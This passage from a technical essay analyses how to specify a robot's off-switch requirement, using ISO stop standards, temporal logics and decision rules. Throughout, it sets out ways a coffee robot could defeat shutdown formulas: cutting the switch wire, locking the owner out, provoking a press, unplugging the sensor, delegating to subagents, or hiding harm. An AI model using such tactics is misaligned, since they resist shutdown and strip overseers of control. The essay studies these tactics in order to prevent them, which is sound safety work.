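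Adding the switch to R still leaves the problem of deriving an S from it. The zoo had a similar requirement, that visitors who have paid can get in. No machine could guarantee this if it is read strictly, because a police cordon might stop them. Jackson and Zave settle for "The machine will not prevent another Enter event". The shutdown requirement needs the same reading, because a robot cannot guarantee that its owner is awake, but it can avoid preventing her from pressing the switch. The turnstile meets its requirement by not locking the barrier while a visitor is in credit and by unlocking it within 250 milliseconds of payment. Those two rules are enough because the lock is the turnstile's only means of keeping anyone out. The robot has more ways to stop its owner, such as locking the door, hiding the switch or talking her out of pressing it, and S has to rule out all of them.

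### Why nobody states it

People have rarely had to state the shutdown requirement to a human assistant, because he stops when someone calls him back. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) gives another example of common sense that a specification has to state. An engineer specifies that a warehouse robot must never hit a wall and feeds this to a synthesiser, a program that constructs a controller from a specification. The synthesiser considers the worst case, in which the walls move and hit the robot, and reports that no controller can meet the specification. It finds one after the engineer adds that walls cannot move, which a human warehouse worker would not need to be told.

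The gap in the warehouse specification was easy to notice because the synthesiser failed and the engineer looked for the reason. A missing requirement does not make the synthesiser fail, because removing a requirement cannot reduce the number of controllers that meet a specification. The synthesiser may instead return a controller that disables the switch.

Another reason the requirement goes unstated is that it concerns the operator's control over the robot and not the task. A customer who is asked what she wants talks about coffee. Engineers also have good reason to keep to the subject. Van Lamsweerde reports Jackson's advice to limit the investigation to the matter at hand, so that someone designing a handbrake controller can ignore the dampers. But he adds that the same designer must consider the air conditioning, because it makes the motor speed up. If the controller is designed to treat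 a faster motor as a sign that the driver wants to leave, it would then release the brake. An engineer who is thinking about coffee can overlook the off switch just as easily.

Kaindl and Ferdigg planned to collect requirements through web questionnaires from people of different ages, educational backgrounds and business sectors, then turn the answers into a draft and send it back for comments. For the off switch, the comments might matter more than the first answers, because people may notice that a list lacks a way to stop the machine even if they hadn't thought to ask for one.

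Safety engineers may miss the omission because much of their work involves looking for things that break. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, deals with failures of functions. Kaindl and Ferdigg point out that a superintelligent system must not create hazards even when all its functions work. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, draw the same distinction between functional safety, which concerns faults in hardware and software, and nominal safety, which concerns the decisions of a system without faults. When a coffee robot disables its off switch, its wheels, gripper and planner all work, so there is no fault to find.

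Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem either, since they check whether the coffee arrives. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that somebody presses the switch on 2 trips in 100. In 50 trial deliveries, a robot that leaves its switch alone will deliver 49 cups on average, and one that disables it will deliver 50. Unless the testers press the switch on purpose and count stopping as a success, the robot that disables its switch will score higher.

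Finally, earlier machines were too weak to violate the requirement. The software in Jackson's lift example can start a motor, set its direction and read sensors at each floor, but it cannot keep a technician away from the mains switch, so writing the requirement down would not have changed its design. Engineers could leave the requirement out of many such systems and never see any harm from it.

LeCun's reply about "moronic objectives" underestimates how easily competent people can leave the safeguard out. His claim that engineers know how to include it is more convincing.

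### Machines with a written stop rule

Engineers wrote the requirement down long ago for industrial machinery. Standard 13850 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 1996) requires a machine's emergency stop to "override all other functions in all operating modes", except that it must not impair devices for releasing trapped people. The stop still overrides other functions in a later edition, *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2015), according to a distributor's overview. That edition also requires the stop to be "available and operational at all times", as quoted in *ISO13850*, a guide by the switch manufacturer IDEC. Together, these clauses supply the shutdown requirement and the priority rule that the coffee order lacks.

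The 2015 edition specifies details that the café customer leaves to common sense. The button is red, any background is yellow, and there is preferably no text, because a worker might hesitate over words he cannot read. Hand-operated buttons should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. They must be directly accessible to the operator and anyone else who might need them, a wider group than the authorised people in the shutdown requirement. If the operator controls the machine from a wireless panel, at least one stop device on the machine itself must always be available. After a stop, only an intentional human action may reset the function, and the instructions must tell people to look for the cause first.

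ISO (2015) applies these rules to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. It leaves the electrical details to another standard, IEC 60204-1. A factory owner who orders a packing machine therefore doesn't have to ask for a stop button, because the rules the machine's builder follows make this implicit requirement explicit. This is good evidence that the coffee order is merely incomplete, since the industry has dealt with the same omission without changing machines' objectives.

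The standards nevertheless assume that the machine will not work against its own stop. To keep the stop "available at all times", the designer has to guard against failed parts, badly placed buttons and confused operators. The 2015 edition sets a minimum reliability for the parts of the control system that perform the stop. That minimum concerns how often parts fail by accident, so it is of little use for predicting the behavior of a robot that has a reason to make them fail. The rules on height and reach likewise assume that the machine does not lock the door or move the button.

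Each way of stopping a machine also depends on assumptions. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, an overview of an older edition of the standard, describes two options. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once or mechanically disconnects the moving parts. A category 1 stop uses the machine's power to bring it to a controlled stop, then cuts the power. A robot carrying hot coffee would spill less with category 1, but if the software that planned the trip also controls the stop, people have to trust it for a few more seconds. Category 0 doesn't depend on the software once the signal arrives, but it works only if cutting the power ends the danger. That is true of a press or a saw, but not of a robot that has already locked the café door or whose program can continue on another computer.

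Railway rules are a little closer to what the robot needs, because they restrict the controlling software as well as the hardware. Sogokon and colleagues quote a requirement from the European Train Control System: after the system trips and commands an emergency brake, it may not revoke the command until the train has stopped and the driver has acknowledged the trip. The software could release the brake earlier, but the rule forbids it. A coffee robot would need many such prohibitions, one for each way it could interfere with a stop.

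### Whether the omissions ever end

Someone who adds the shutdown requirement may have fixed only the first gap that a critic happened to mention. In 1980 the computer scientist John McCarthy described a problem of this sort, now known as the qualification problem. For someone to cross a river in a rowboat, the oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right size for each other. Anyone can add to this list of conditions without ever completing it. Writing about requirements, Jackson similarly says that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions.

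McCarthy's problem concerns the conditions under which an action succeeds, so in the café it is primarily the robot's problem. "Nobody switches the robot off" is one of the countless conditions for delivering the coffee, and a better planner will discover more of them. The customer has to worry about what the robot may do to secure each condition. She would accept the robot mopping up a puddle in its path but not removing the person at the switch, and a longer list of conditions does not help the robot distinguish the two.

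Economists and lawyers face the same difficulty with contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare a machine's objective to a contract that cannot cover every situation. Human contracts still work, they argue, because law and culture supply the terms that the parties left out. A machine that optimises its written objective has no access to those implied terms, so they propose research into machines that can fill the gaps as people do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues also list the mismatch between specified and intended goals among the dangers of building AI agents. If the gaps in a specification are endless, engineers cannot close them all by adding requirements one at a time.

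The engineer can answer that she does not need to complete the list of requirements before the robot starts work. Suppose the order leaves out ten things that matter, and people notice each mistake within a day. If the switch works, they can stop the robot, add the missing requirement and start it again, so each mistake lasts at most about a day. If the robot has disabled the switch, each mistake can continue for as long as the robot runs. The shutdown requirement matters more than the others on the list because it lets people correct the rest.

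The economics of contracts also supports this answer. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that because no contract covers everything, it matters who has the right to decide what the contract leaves out. An off switch gives people part of that right. They can stop the robot when they see that it has frozen the coffee to avoid spilling it, even if they did not foresee that it might.

An off switch can make up for a missing requirement only if people notice the mistake in time and can repair it. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory was free to stop it and still went bankrupt. If the robot scalds a child on its first trip, switching it off only prevents further accidents. The specification therefore has to include requirements against sudden or irreversible harm from the start, however good the switch is.

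The shutdown requirement can also be incomplete. Someone has to decide, for example, whether it forbids hiding a spill that would have made the owner reach for the button. If a gap like this keeps people from stopping the robot, they cannot rely on stopping it to fix the gap. This is therefore the one requirement that engineers cannot leave to later correction, and they have to get its wording substantially right before the robot is capable enough to exploit a mistake in it. The requirement at least covers much less than everything people value, since it concerns only the ways a particular robot could keep particular people from stopping it. Engineers can shorten that list by building a robot with fewer abilities.

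## Writing the shutdown requirement in temporal logic

Writing the shutdown requirement in temporal logic is one way to get the wording right. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what is true always, eventually, at the next step, or until something else becomes true. A formula has a single meaning, so a program can search for plans that satisfy the formula but defeat its purpose. Most of the obvious formulas for an off switch allow such a plan.

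### Always, eventually and next

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes the runs of a system. A run is an infinite sequence of moments, and at each moment some basic statements, such as "the robot is off", are true and others are false. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) gives the usual meanings of the operators:

- G p means that p holds now and always from now on.
- F p means that p holds now or at some later moment.
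- X p means that p holds at the next moment.
- p U q means that q holds now or later, and p holds until then.

The signs ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and". The formula p → q means "if p then q" and is true whenever p is false.

A short formula can allow behavior that its writer meant to rule out. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) considers a robot that has to visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), but a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this formula. To rule that out, the expert has to add (¬office) U kitchen, which keeps the robot out of the office until it reaches the kitchen.

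Engineers distinguish safety properties, which forbid something bad at every moment, from liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from an aircraft's control system, which must never be in take-off and landing mode at once (safety) and must eventually reach cruising altitude (liveness). Observing both modes at once is enough to prove that the safety property was violated. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) point out in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* that no single moment can prove a violation of a liveness property, because the observer may just not have waited long enough. For the coffee robot, "never cut the wire to the switch" is a safety property and "eventually bring coffee" is a liveness property.

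### A coffee robot with 24 states

A small model is enough for trying out formulas. It records four facts about the coffee robot:

- where it is: at the desk without coffee, at the counter, or back at the desk with the cup;
- whether its power is on;
- whether its off switch works;
- whether its owner is able to reach the switch.

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 states. Time passes in rounds. In each round the robot makes one move, and then the owner may press the switch if she can reach it. The robot can walk one leg of the trip, cut the wire to the switch, lock the owner out, shut itself down or wait. A press on a working switch turns the robot off before its next move, and it stays off. A press on a switch with a cut wire doesn't turn the robot off, but the robot detects the press and can respond by shutting itself down. In the formulas, "coffee" means the cup is on the desk, "press" means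 the owner presses the switch, and "off" means the robot's power is off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give the human a switch to press and the robot a way to disable it. The rest of the model is invented for illustration, as are the formulas the owner tries and the plans that defeat them.

Her first formula is F coffee. LTL contains no probabilities, so a plan satisfies the formula only if coffee arrives on every run that her choices can produce. Walking straight to the counter fails because on one run she presses the switch in the first round. Cutting the wire first succeeds because the cup is then on the desk in the third round whatever she does, and locking her out first also succeeds. In Russell's toy problem, a delay or a risk of failure could outweigh a small chance of being switched off, but here neither can, because one bad run disqualifies a plan, however unlikely that run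 is.

Two kinds of program can reveal this. One is a synthesiser, as in the warehouse example. Every controller it could return for F coffee disables the switch or stops the owner from pressing it before the trip is over. The other is a model checker, which explores every state a finished design can reach and either confirms that a formula holds or returns a counterexample, a run that violates it. If an engineer checks F coffee on a robot that walks straight to the counter, the counterexample is "walk, press, off for ever". She may treat this as a bug and fix it by protecting the robot from the switch.

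The engineer can also use the model checker to search for bad plans. She lets the robot make any move and checks whether G(coffee → (works ∧ able)) holds, meaning that whenever there is coffee on the desk, the switch works and the owner can reach it. The model checker can return the counterexample "cut the wire, walk, walk". The search doesn't require a theory of why a robot would do this, but the engineer has to think of the property to check, and the model has to include cutting the wire as a possible move.

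### A published coffee mission

Roboticists have published a real specification for fetching coffee. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, in *PsALM*, present a set of tools that turns structured English into temporal logic, and they demonstrate it on a robot in a university building. The robot goes to the coffee machine, uses it to make coffee and delivers the coffee to an employee. They build the mission from two ready-made patterns. "Strict Ordered Visit" makes the robot visit places in a fixed order, and "Instantaneous Reaction" makes it start the delivery when it detects an employee. With the machine and the employee filled in, the template of the first pattern becomes

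F(machine ∧ F employee) ∧ (¬employee U machine) ∧ (¬machine U (machine ∧ X(¬machine U employee))).

The robot must reach the machine and later the employee. It must not reach the employee first, and it must not return to the machine in between.

Menghi and colleagues do not mention stopping the robot or switching it off. Their mission is a more careful version of F coffee, and pressing the off switch while the robot is on its way to the employee would violate it. The omission does no harm in their scenario because the robot cannot tamper with a switch. The pattern for reactions could also have expressed a stop rule, with "press" as the trigger and "shut down" as the response.

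The patterns come from a catalogue of 22, which Menghi and colleagues drew from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature. One of those requirements mentions shutting down the machines a robot inspects, rather than the robot itself. The robot patrols a site and reads valve levers and gauges at four checkpoints to decide whether some of the machines need to be shut down.

### A rule about what follows a press

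The owner keeps F coffee and adds the rule

G(press → X off),

which requires the robot to be off at the moment after any press. Cutting the wire no longer works. If she presses the dead switch, the robot must either shut itself down and bring no coffee, or carry on and break the rule.

The robot can still satisfy the specification by locking its owner out. It locks the door, walks to the counter and walks back. Nobody presses the switch, so "if press, then off" is true at every moment because its first half is always false. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The robot meets a rule of the form "if A then B" by making sure that A never happens. The rule covers what happens after a press, but it doesn't guarantee that the owner can press the switch, as she had assumed.

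The two formulas also conflict if the owner may press the switch before the robot's first move, because the robot must then be off at the next moment and cannot bring coffee. In *Unsynthesizable Cores*, Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014) separate two reasons why a synthesiser may find no controller. A specification is unsatisfiable if the robot cannot achieve it in any environment, and unrealizable if the robot can achieve it in some environments but at least one permitted environment can prevent it. In their example, a robot must reach a goal at the far end of a hallway but stay out of one region whenever it senses a person, so a person who is always in view keeps it from the goal for ever. The coffee specification is likewise unrealizable rather than unsatisfiable, because the robot can meet it when the owner leaves the switch alone.

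Raman and Kress-Gazit's method narrows such a failure down to a minimal set of conflicting requirements. For the coffee robot, it would identify the order for coffee and the rule that makes the robot stop after a press. It would not show which one to relax, and deleting the stop rule is one repair that could remove the conflict. The risk of losing that rule is greater when a program makes the repair. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) describes methods that add newly observed behaviour of the environment to a specification's assumptions and, where necessary, weaken the system's guarantees until a controller exists again. An unexpected press is newly observed behaviour, and the stop rule is a guarantee, so an engineer using such a method on this robot would have to exempt the stop rule from weakening. The engineer could also resolve the conflict by ranking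 the two requirements.

The owner can avoid the clash by making the order for coffee conditional:

(G ¬press) → F coffee.

The robot now has to bring her coffee only if nobody ever presses the switch. This requirement and the stop rule together form the first specification that a well-behaved robot can meet even when she may press the switch before her coffee arrives. The robot walks to the counter and back, and it stops if she presses the switch.

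A badly behaved robot can also satisfy the formula. It can still lock her out, or it can escape the task by provoking her to press the switch. Suppose the model also lets the robot charge at her with boiling water, and she always responds by pressing the switch. The robot then goes off, as the stop rule requires, and no longer has to deliver coffee because somebody has pressed. A robot that maximised its expected number of cups would never do this. But a synthesiser treats all controllers that satisfy the formula as equally good, and one that favours short plans would choose a single charge over a two-leg trip.

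In the version of the shutdown problem that Thorstad takes from Thornley, the robot must not try to prevent or cause a button press. The ban on causing a press would rule out the boiling water. Thorstad drops that ban because he does not assume that encouraging shutdown is undesirable when an agent's own actions would lead to catastrophe. For example, a coffee robot that detects a leak in its boiler ought to draw attention to itself. The owner therefore needs a rule that distinguishes warning her from frightening her, which a formula that mentions only presses cannot do. Thorstad also limits the requirement to specified circumstances and replaces the button with any request to shut down. This covers an owner who shouts "stop", but it requires a definition of what counts as a request.

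### Controllers that defeat their own assumptions

The trick with the boiling water has a well-known parallel in automatic controller synthesis. Engineers usually give a synthesiser an implication, assumptions → guarantees, in which the assumptions describe the environment and the guarantees describe what the system must do. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises his team's owners that he will win a match if none of his players gets injured. To keep his promise, he can either work hard to win or injure one of his own players in the last few minutes.

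In the formal example, a client sends requests and a system should grant each one at the next moment. The engineer assumes that the client makes infinitely many requests and never repeats one before it receives a grant. The specification is an implication that requires grants only if both assumptions hold, so the system can satisfy it by granting nothing. After its first request, the client must then either repeat the request without a grant, which breaks the second assumption, or stop making requests, which breaks the first.

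Synthesis tools often use a restricted part of LTL called GR(1), for which they can find controllers much faster. Bloem and colleagues explain that GR(1) synthesis uses a stricter reading of the implication, under which the system must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. This blocks the trick in the example. But the trick works again if the system only has to grant each request eventually, because no finite delay breaks that guarantee. "Eventually bring coffee" has the same form, so the stricter reading would not stop the coffee robot from provoking a press.

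Bloem and colleagues want a system to satisfy the implication and also to fulfil its guarantees as well as possible when assumptions fail, keep trying when it cannot be sure of success, and allow or help the environment to keep the assumptions. They have mishaps in mind, such as a 101st aircraft arriving at a flight control system built for fewer than 100. But a press on the off switch is an instruction, and if designers gave the coffee robot extra credit for delivering coffee despite it, they would restore the robot's original reason to disable the switch.

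Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) show in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* that slugs, a standard synthesis tool, produces controllers of this kind. They consider a maze three cells wide and two cells high, with walls that force all traffic between the rows through the middle column. A robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners again and again. A second robot gets in its way, but the engineers assume that it visits the other two corners again and again, so it always clears the passage eventually. Instead of taking turns, the first robot that slugs produced waits until the other has gone up, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The other robot can never reach that corner again, so the assumption fails and the first robot no longer has to visit anything.

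The remedy that Majumdar and colleagues propose is a further requirement, which they call non-conflictingness. Whatever has happened so far, the environment must still have some way to go on that fulfils its liveness assumptions. They added an algorithm for this to slugs and compared it with the usual one on larger mazes:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Usual algorithm: states in controller | Usual algorithm: time | Non-conflicting: states in controller | Non-conflicting: time |
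| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 2 | 10 | under 1 s | 46 | under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | under 1 s | 1,401 | 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 21 s | 5,799 | 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | under 1 s | 2,144 | 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | under 1 s | 14,259 | 32 s |

Every controller in the second column blocks the other robot. These controllers are smaller largely because blocking lets them avoid work. When Majumdar and colleagues changed the rules so that the other robot could move two cells at a time and jump over the first, blocking became impossible, and the usual algorithm needed 3,926 states for the 3 × 20 maze, compared with 6,000 for theirs. A synthesiser that favours small controllers will therefore tend to produce one that blocks the other robot when it can.

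The requirement in Majumdar and colleagues' work partly applies to off switches, though they do not discuss them. If the engineer writes down the assumption that the owner can reach the switch again and again, a non-conflicting robot must not lock her out permanently. It may still lock her out until the coffee is on the desk and then open the door, because at every moment there is still a possible future in which she reaches the switch again and again.

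They also note that non-conflictingness presupposes an environment that can use whatever opening the system leaves. In the maze, the other robot might have to return to the lower left corner to recharge before it can go up, and the supposedly non-conflicting controller would then block it. Similarly, an owner who uses a wheelchair can't reach the off switch if the only route left is a fire escape.

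In *Admissibility Over Winning*, Muvvala and Lahijanian (2024) instead seek robot strategies that are "winning and cooperative when possible, and nonviolating and hopeful when necessary". This works when the owner may press the switch first. The robot has no plan that is sure to bring coffee, so it sets off in case she leaves the switch alone, and stops if she presses it. But when the robot moves first, it can guarantee success by locking her out. A robot that aims to win whenever it can has no reason to give up that plan unless the specification rules it out.

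### From forbidden acts to an ability

The owner could forbid the acts themselves with G ¬cut ∧ G ¬lock. These are safety properties, so an observer can catch a breach the moment it happens. They are also enough in the 24-state model, because the robot has no other way to keep her from the switch. In a real café, it could stand a tray rack in front of the button or ask the barista to keep her talking. A synthesiser can find such an act only if someone has included it in the model, and an engineer who had thought of it would have forbidden it too.

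She could instead forbid the result, with G(works ∧ able). The robot must then ensure that the switch always works and that she can always reach it, which it cannot do, since a fuse may blow or she may go home. She wants to state that at every moment she can force the robot to be off.

No LTL formula about presses, coffee and power expresses this. An obedient robot leaves the door open and stops when she presses the off switch. A second robot pulls a self-locking door shut behind it as it sets off, so its only possible run is one in which nobody presses the switch and the coffee arrives. The obedient robot has the same run when she doesn't want to stop it. An LTL formula holds for a robot if it holds on all of that robot's runs, so any formula about presses, coffee and power that holds for the obedient robot also holds for the second. Majumdar and colleagues use the same kind of argument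 to show that non-conflictingness is not a property of single runs.

The two robots differ in the runs that could have happened. Computation tree logic (CTL) can describe these runs because it treats the future as a tree that branches wherever more than one thing can happen next. It adds the signs A, for "on all futures from here", and E, for "on some future from here". The formula AG EF off means that, from every moment the system can reach, some future leads to the robot being off. Majumdar and colleagues' requirement has the same AG EF form, with the environment's goal in place of "off".

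"Some future" is too weak when the owner is not the only one who makes choices. After the robot has locked her out, it could still shut itself down, so a future with "off" in it exists and the formula holds. The formula would also hold if a barista might trip over the power cable and unplug the robot. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) makes the general distinction between "how" a system evolves, which the older logics express, and "who" can direct it.

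Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, describe a logic for the second kind of statement, known as ATL. It treats a system as a game. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩p means that the players in group A have a strategy that makes p true whatever the other players do. In the card game bridge, for example, ⟨⟨West, East⟩⟩F win means that these two partners can make sure of winning. The owner's requirement becomes

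⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨owner⟩⟩X off.

The first bracket is empty, so what follows has to hold whatever anyone does. The formula requires that at every moment the owner can make sure the robot is off at the next moment. If the formula used F instead of X, the robot could delay her until it had delivered the coffee, provided that she could stop it eventually.

### Which robot the owner has to beat

"Whatever the other players do" includes whatever the robot does, and the verdict depends on which of its possible actions count.

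If the formula covers every move the robot could make in the model, it includes the move that locks the owner out, after which she cannot force a shutdown. The formula is then false for any robot that can lock the door, even an obedient one that never would. Its truth depends on the robot's body and surroundings, not its policy, so a robot can pass if its builders leave it no way to reach the switch, the wire or the door. Bloem and colleagues describe a similar check from earlier work on synthesis, in which the environment must be able to keep its assumptions whatever the system does. They call that condition rather strong.

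If instead only the moves in the robot's actual policy count, the obedient robot passes and the one that locks the door fails, as the owner wants. These results hold only as long as the robot keeps to that policy. A robot whose wire has broken also passes if its software shuts it down whenever she presses the off switch, even though her power to stop it now depends entirely on the software continuing to do so.

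A third test lies between these two. The robot follows its policy until the owner decides to stop it, and from then on it may do anything it can. A robot with a working wire passes, because pressing the switch cuts its power before its next move. The robot with the broken wire fails, because it could ignore her. This test suits an owner who trusts the policy in ordinary operation and wants the switch in case the policy goes wrong.

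ATL expresses the third test. Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga point out in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies* that strategies in ATL are revocable, which means that when the logic evaluates the goal, it no longer holds the player to the strategy she chose. In the formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G ⟨⟨owner⟩⟩X off, the robot is therefore free to depart from its policy once the evaluation reaches the inner part, and the owner must be able to stop it anyway. With irrevocable strategies, the robot stays bound, and the formula requires only that some fixed policy always leaves the owner in control. This is the weaker test that the broken wire passes. The paper does not apply this distinction to off switches. An engineer who copies such a formula from one logic into the other changes what it requires of the wiring.

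*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) formally defines when an off button works in a one-round game. The robot can disable the button and act, wait for the human's decision, or shut itself off. The button is functional in a state if waiting, followed by the human answering "off", leads to a shut-down state. This condition covers only a robot that waits, so it doesn't show what the human could do about one that never waits. The definition also counts any state that follows from waiting and an "off" answer as a shut-down state. Read literally, this makes every button functional, even one with a cut wire. The condition can rule out a broken button only if someone independently specifies the states in which the robot is off.

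### What a working switch leaves open

An owner who can force the robot off at every moment may still have little control over it. Suppose the robot scalds a customer and mops up before the owner looks round. The ATL formula holds throughout, because she could have pressed the switch at any time. It also holds if the robot convinces her that the customer was already hurt, or that switching the robot off would ruin the coffee machine.

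*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions that a person must meet to reduce the risks of a system she supervises. She needs causal power over the system or its effects, such as the power to stop a factory robot with a button. She also needs epistemic access (knowing enough about what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. The ATL formula covers only causal power. A robot that hides the scalding removes her epistemic access, and one that manipulates her weakens her control over her own actions.

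A stricter reading of ATL accounts for part of what she knows. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) reads ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ as "A can identify and execute a strategy". If an owner faces two identical buttons and doesn't know which one is connected, a strategy that turns the robot off exists, but she can't identify it. The stricter reading doesn't help with the scalded customer, because there she knows how to stop the robot but lacks a reason to. The engineer would need to cover that case with formulas about what the robot must report, such as G(spill → X told), and the robot could satisfy "told" in as many unintended ways as "press".

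Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that operators grow less cautious as they become familiar with a system, and that people may give it less input as they come to trust it. If the engineer's proof assumes that the owner keeps watching the robot, it may no longer apply after the robot has worked well for a month.

Another difficulty is that "press" in the formulas refers to a sensor reading, not to the press itself. In Raman and Kress-Gazit's set-up, the robot's sensors read the truth values of all statements about the environment, and each value is the simplified yes-or-no state of some lower-level component. The rule G(press → X off) therefore governs what the robot does when its sensor reports a press. If the robot unplugs the sensor, it never receives that report, so it satisfies the rule vacuously even while the owner presses the button.

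The meaning of "off" is just as open to dispute. *Human Control* (2023) models a shutdown problem that separates the AI's decision to obey from the event of shutting down, which covers the system and any subagents (other agents that act on its behalf). If the requirement didn't cover subagents, the coffee robot could send a second robot to the counter, then turn off promptly when its switch was pressed. The formula would be true, but the second robot, which has no switch, would continue the errand.

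*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists wrongly grounded goals and omitted constraints among the causes of unsafe robot behaviour, and distinguishes formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence. The shutdown requirement needs both. A model checker can prove that a policy satisfies the formula in the model, but tests on the physical machine are needed to check that "press" is true exactly when somebody presses the switch and that "off" is true only when everything has stopped.

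Some of those tests can continue while the robot is in use. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe monitors that check a specification as the system runs and can trigger a shutdown when they detect a failure. A monitor can catch a breach of the stop rule if it has its own connection to the button and the robot can't tamper with it. The owner's ability to stop the robot is harder to monitor. When nobody presses the button, a working button and one with a cut wire can produce the same record, so somebody has to press it from time to time and see whether the robot stops.

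## Ranking shutdown above the task

The coffee robot may disable its switch even if its specification contains a correct formula for the shutdown requirement. If the owner presses the switch before the cup reaches her desk, the robot can't both stop and deliver the coffee, so the specification must rank one above the other. It must also set an acceptable level of risk to the switch, because any robot that moves might bump into something and break the switch.

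Engineers can penalize the robot for disabling the switch, rank shutdown strictly above the task, or cap the probability of harm to the switch. In an example that compares these options, a robot completes its order with probability 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone and with probability 1 if it disables the switch. A completed order is worth V, which is 1 for a single cup and 1,000 for catering a conference. Walking to the counter has a one-in-a-billion chance of accidentally damaging the switch.

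### A penalty for disabling the switch

Disabling the switch raises the expected value of the order by 0.01V, so a robot with a penalty of w disables it whenever 0.01V exceeds w. If w is 1, the break-even point is V = 100. For a single cup, the robot would gain 0.01 and lose 1, so it leaves the switch alone. For the conference, it would gain 10 and lose 1, so it disables the switch. The penalty of 0.02 that was enough to answer Russell's toy problem fails for any order worth more than two cups.

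A larger penalty only moves the break-even point. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies the equivalent case of a bonus for following the shutdown instruction. The bonus has to exceed the most that the robot could gain on its task by disobeying, and it has to grow with the number of tasks. If the coffee robot incurs its penalty of 1 only once, disabling the switch becomes worthwhile when it has more than 100 single cups left to bring. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every obedient plan would then have infinite value, and the robot would have no reason to prefer an obedient plan that brings coffee to one that brings none.

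Penalties do let the robot work. The accidental risk to the switch subtracts only a billionth of w from its score, so it walks to the counter. But *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) notes that good weights depend heavily on the scenario and that people easily misinterpret them. An engineer who tunes w on single cups will see the robot behave well in every test and get no warning that the same w may fail at the conference.

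### Strict priority

Under lexicographic priority, a lower-ranked goal matters only when options tie on every higher-ranked one. Suppose the robot ranks its plans by the probability that the switch keeps working, and uses V, the value of the coffee, only to break ties. Disabling the switch scores 0 on the first measure, so no value of V can rank it above a plan that leaves the switch some chance of working.

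Walking to the counter scores 0.999999999 and standing still scores 1. Because the two plans don't tie, the coffee never counts and the robot stands still. If padding the switch with napkins makes an accident slightly less likely, the robot will do that instead, and then look for the next tiny improvement. In Benavoli and colleagues' example of the same problem, a robot with a strict rule against killing might refuse the order "take the car and fetch me a coffee", because driving always carries some chance of killing someone.

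Halder and colleagues, who plan routes for self-driving cars, describe the same oversensitivity. If one route violates the top rule by 3.005 and another by 3.006, the planner chooses the first, even if it is far worse on every other rule. To fix this, they group violations into intervals and treat all violations in an interval as equal. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h might count the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while exceeding it by 10 km/h might count as worse.

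This coarser scale alone would not get the coffee robot moving, because Halder and colleagues keep a separate interval for a violation of exactly zero. If the engineer measured violation by the probability of damage, standing still would fall into that interval and walking would fall into the next one up. For the robot to move, she would also have to count a one-in-a-billion risk as no violation.

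### A limit on the probability

A constrained MDP makes that decision explicit. The robot looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep some other quantity below a limit. Here the quantity is the probability that the robot makes the switch stop working, and the limit might be one in a million per trip. Walking is well within the limit, but disabling the switch on purpose raises the probability to one, so the constraint rules it out whatever the order is worth.

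| Ranking | Single cup (V = 1) | Conference (V = 1,000) | One-in-a-billion accident risk | What someone has to choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty of 1 | leaves the switch alone | disables the switch | walks | the penalty |
| Strict priority | leaves the switch alone | leaves the switch alone | stands still | the order |
| Limit of one in a million | leaves the switch alone | leaves the switch alone | walks | the limit |

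Choosing the limit is harder than the table suggests, because a limit that looks strict for one trip may be loose for a fleet. If a café chain's robots make 10,000 trips a day and take the maximum allowed risk on each, they will break a switch about every 100 days. The specification gives them a reason to take that much risk because it doesn't penalize risk below the limit, even when a shortcut with a 0.9 in a million chance of harming the switch saves only a second.

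A limit on probability also does not distinguish accidents from deliberate acts. The best policy in a constrained MDP sometimes includes a random choice, and the coffee robot could use one to disable its switch deliberately on nearly one trip in a million. For the conference, that raises the expected value by only about 0.00001, but a maximiser would still do it. An engineer can prevent this by banning deliberate acts outright and keeping the limit for accidents, though she still has to name the acts she bans.

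Finally, every policy may exceed the limit. Suppose the limit covers every cause of failure, and a thunderstorm gives the switch a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing whatever the robot does. If the limit is lower than that, a constrained MDP has no solution and the robot has no instructions for the storm.

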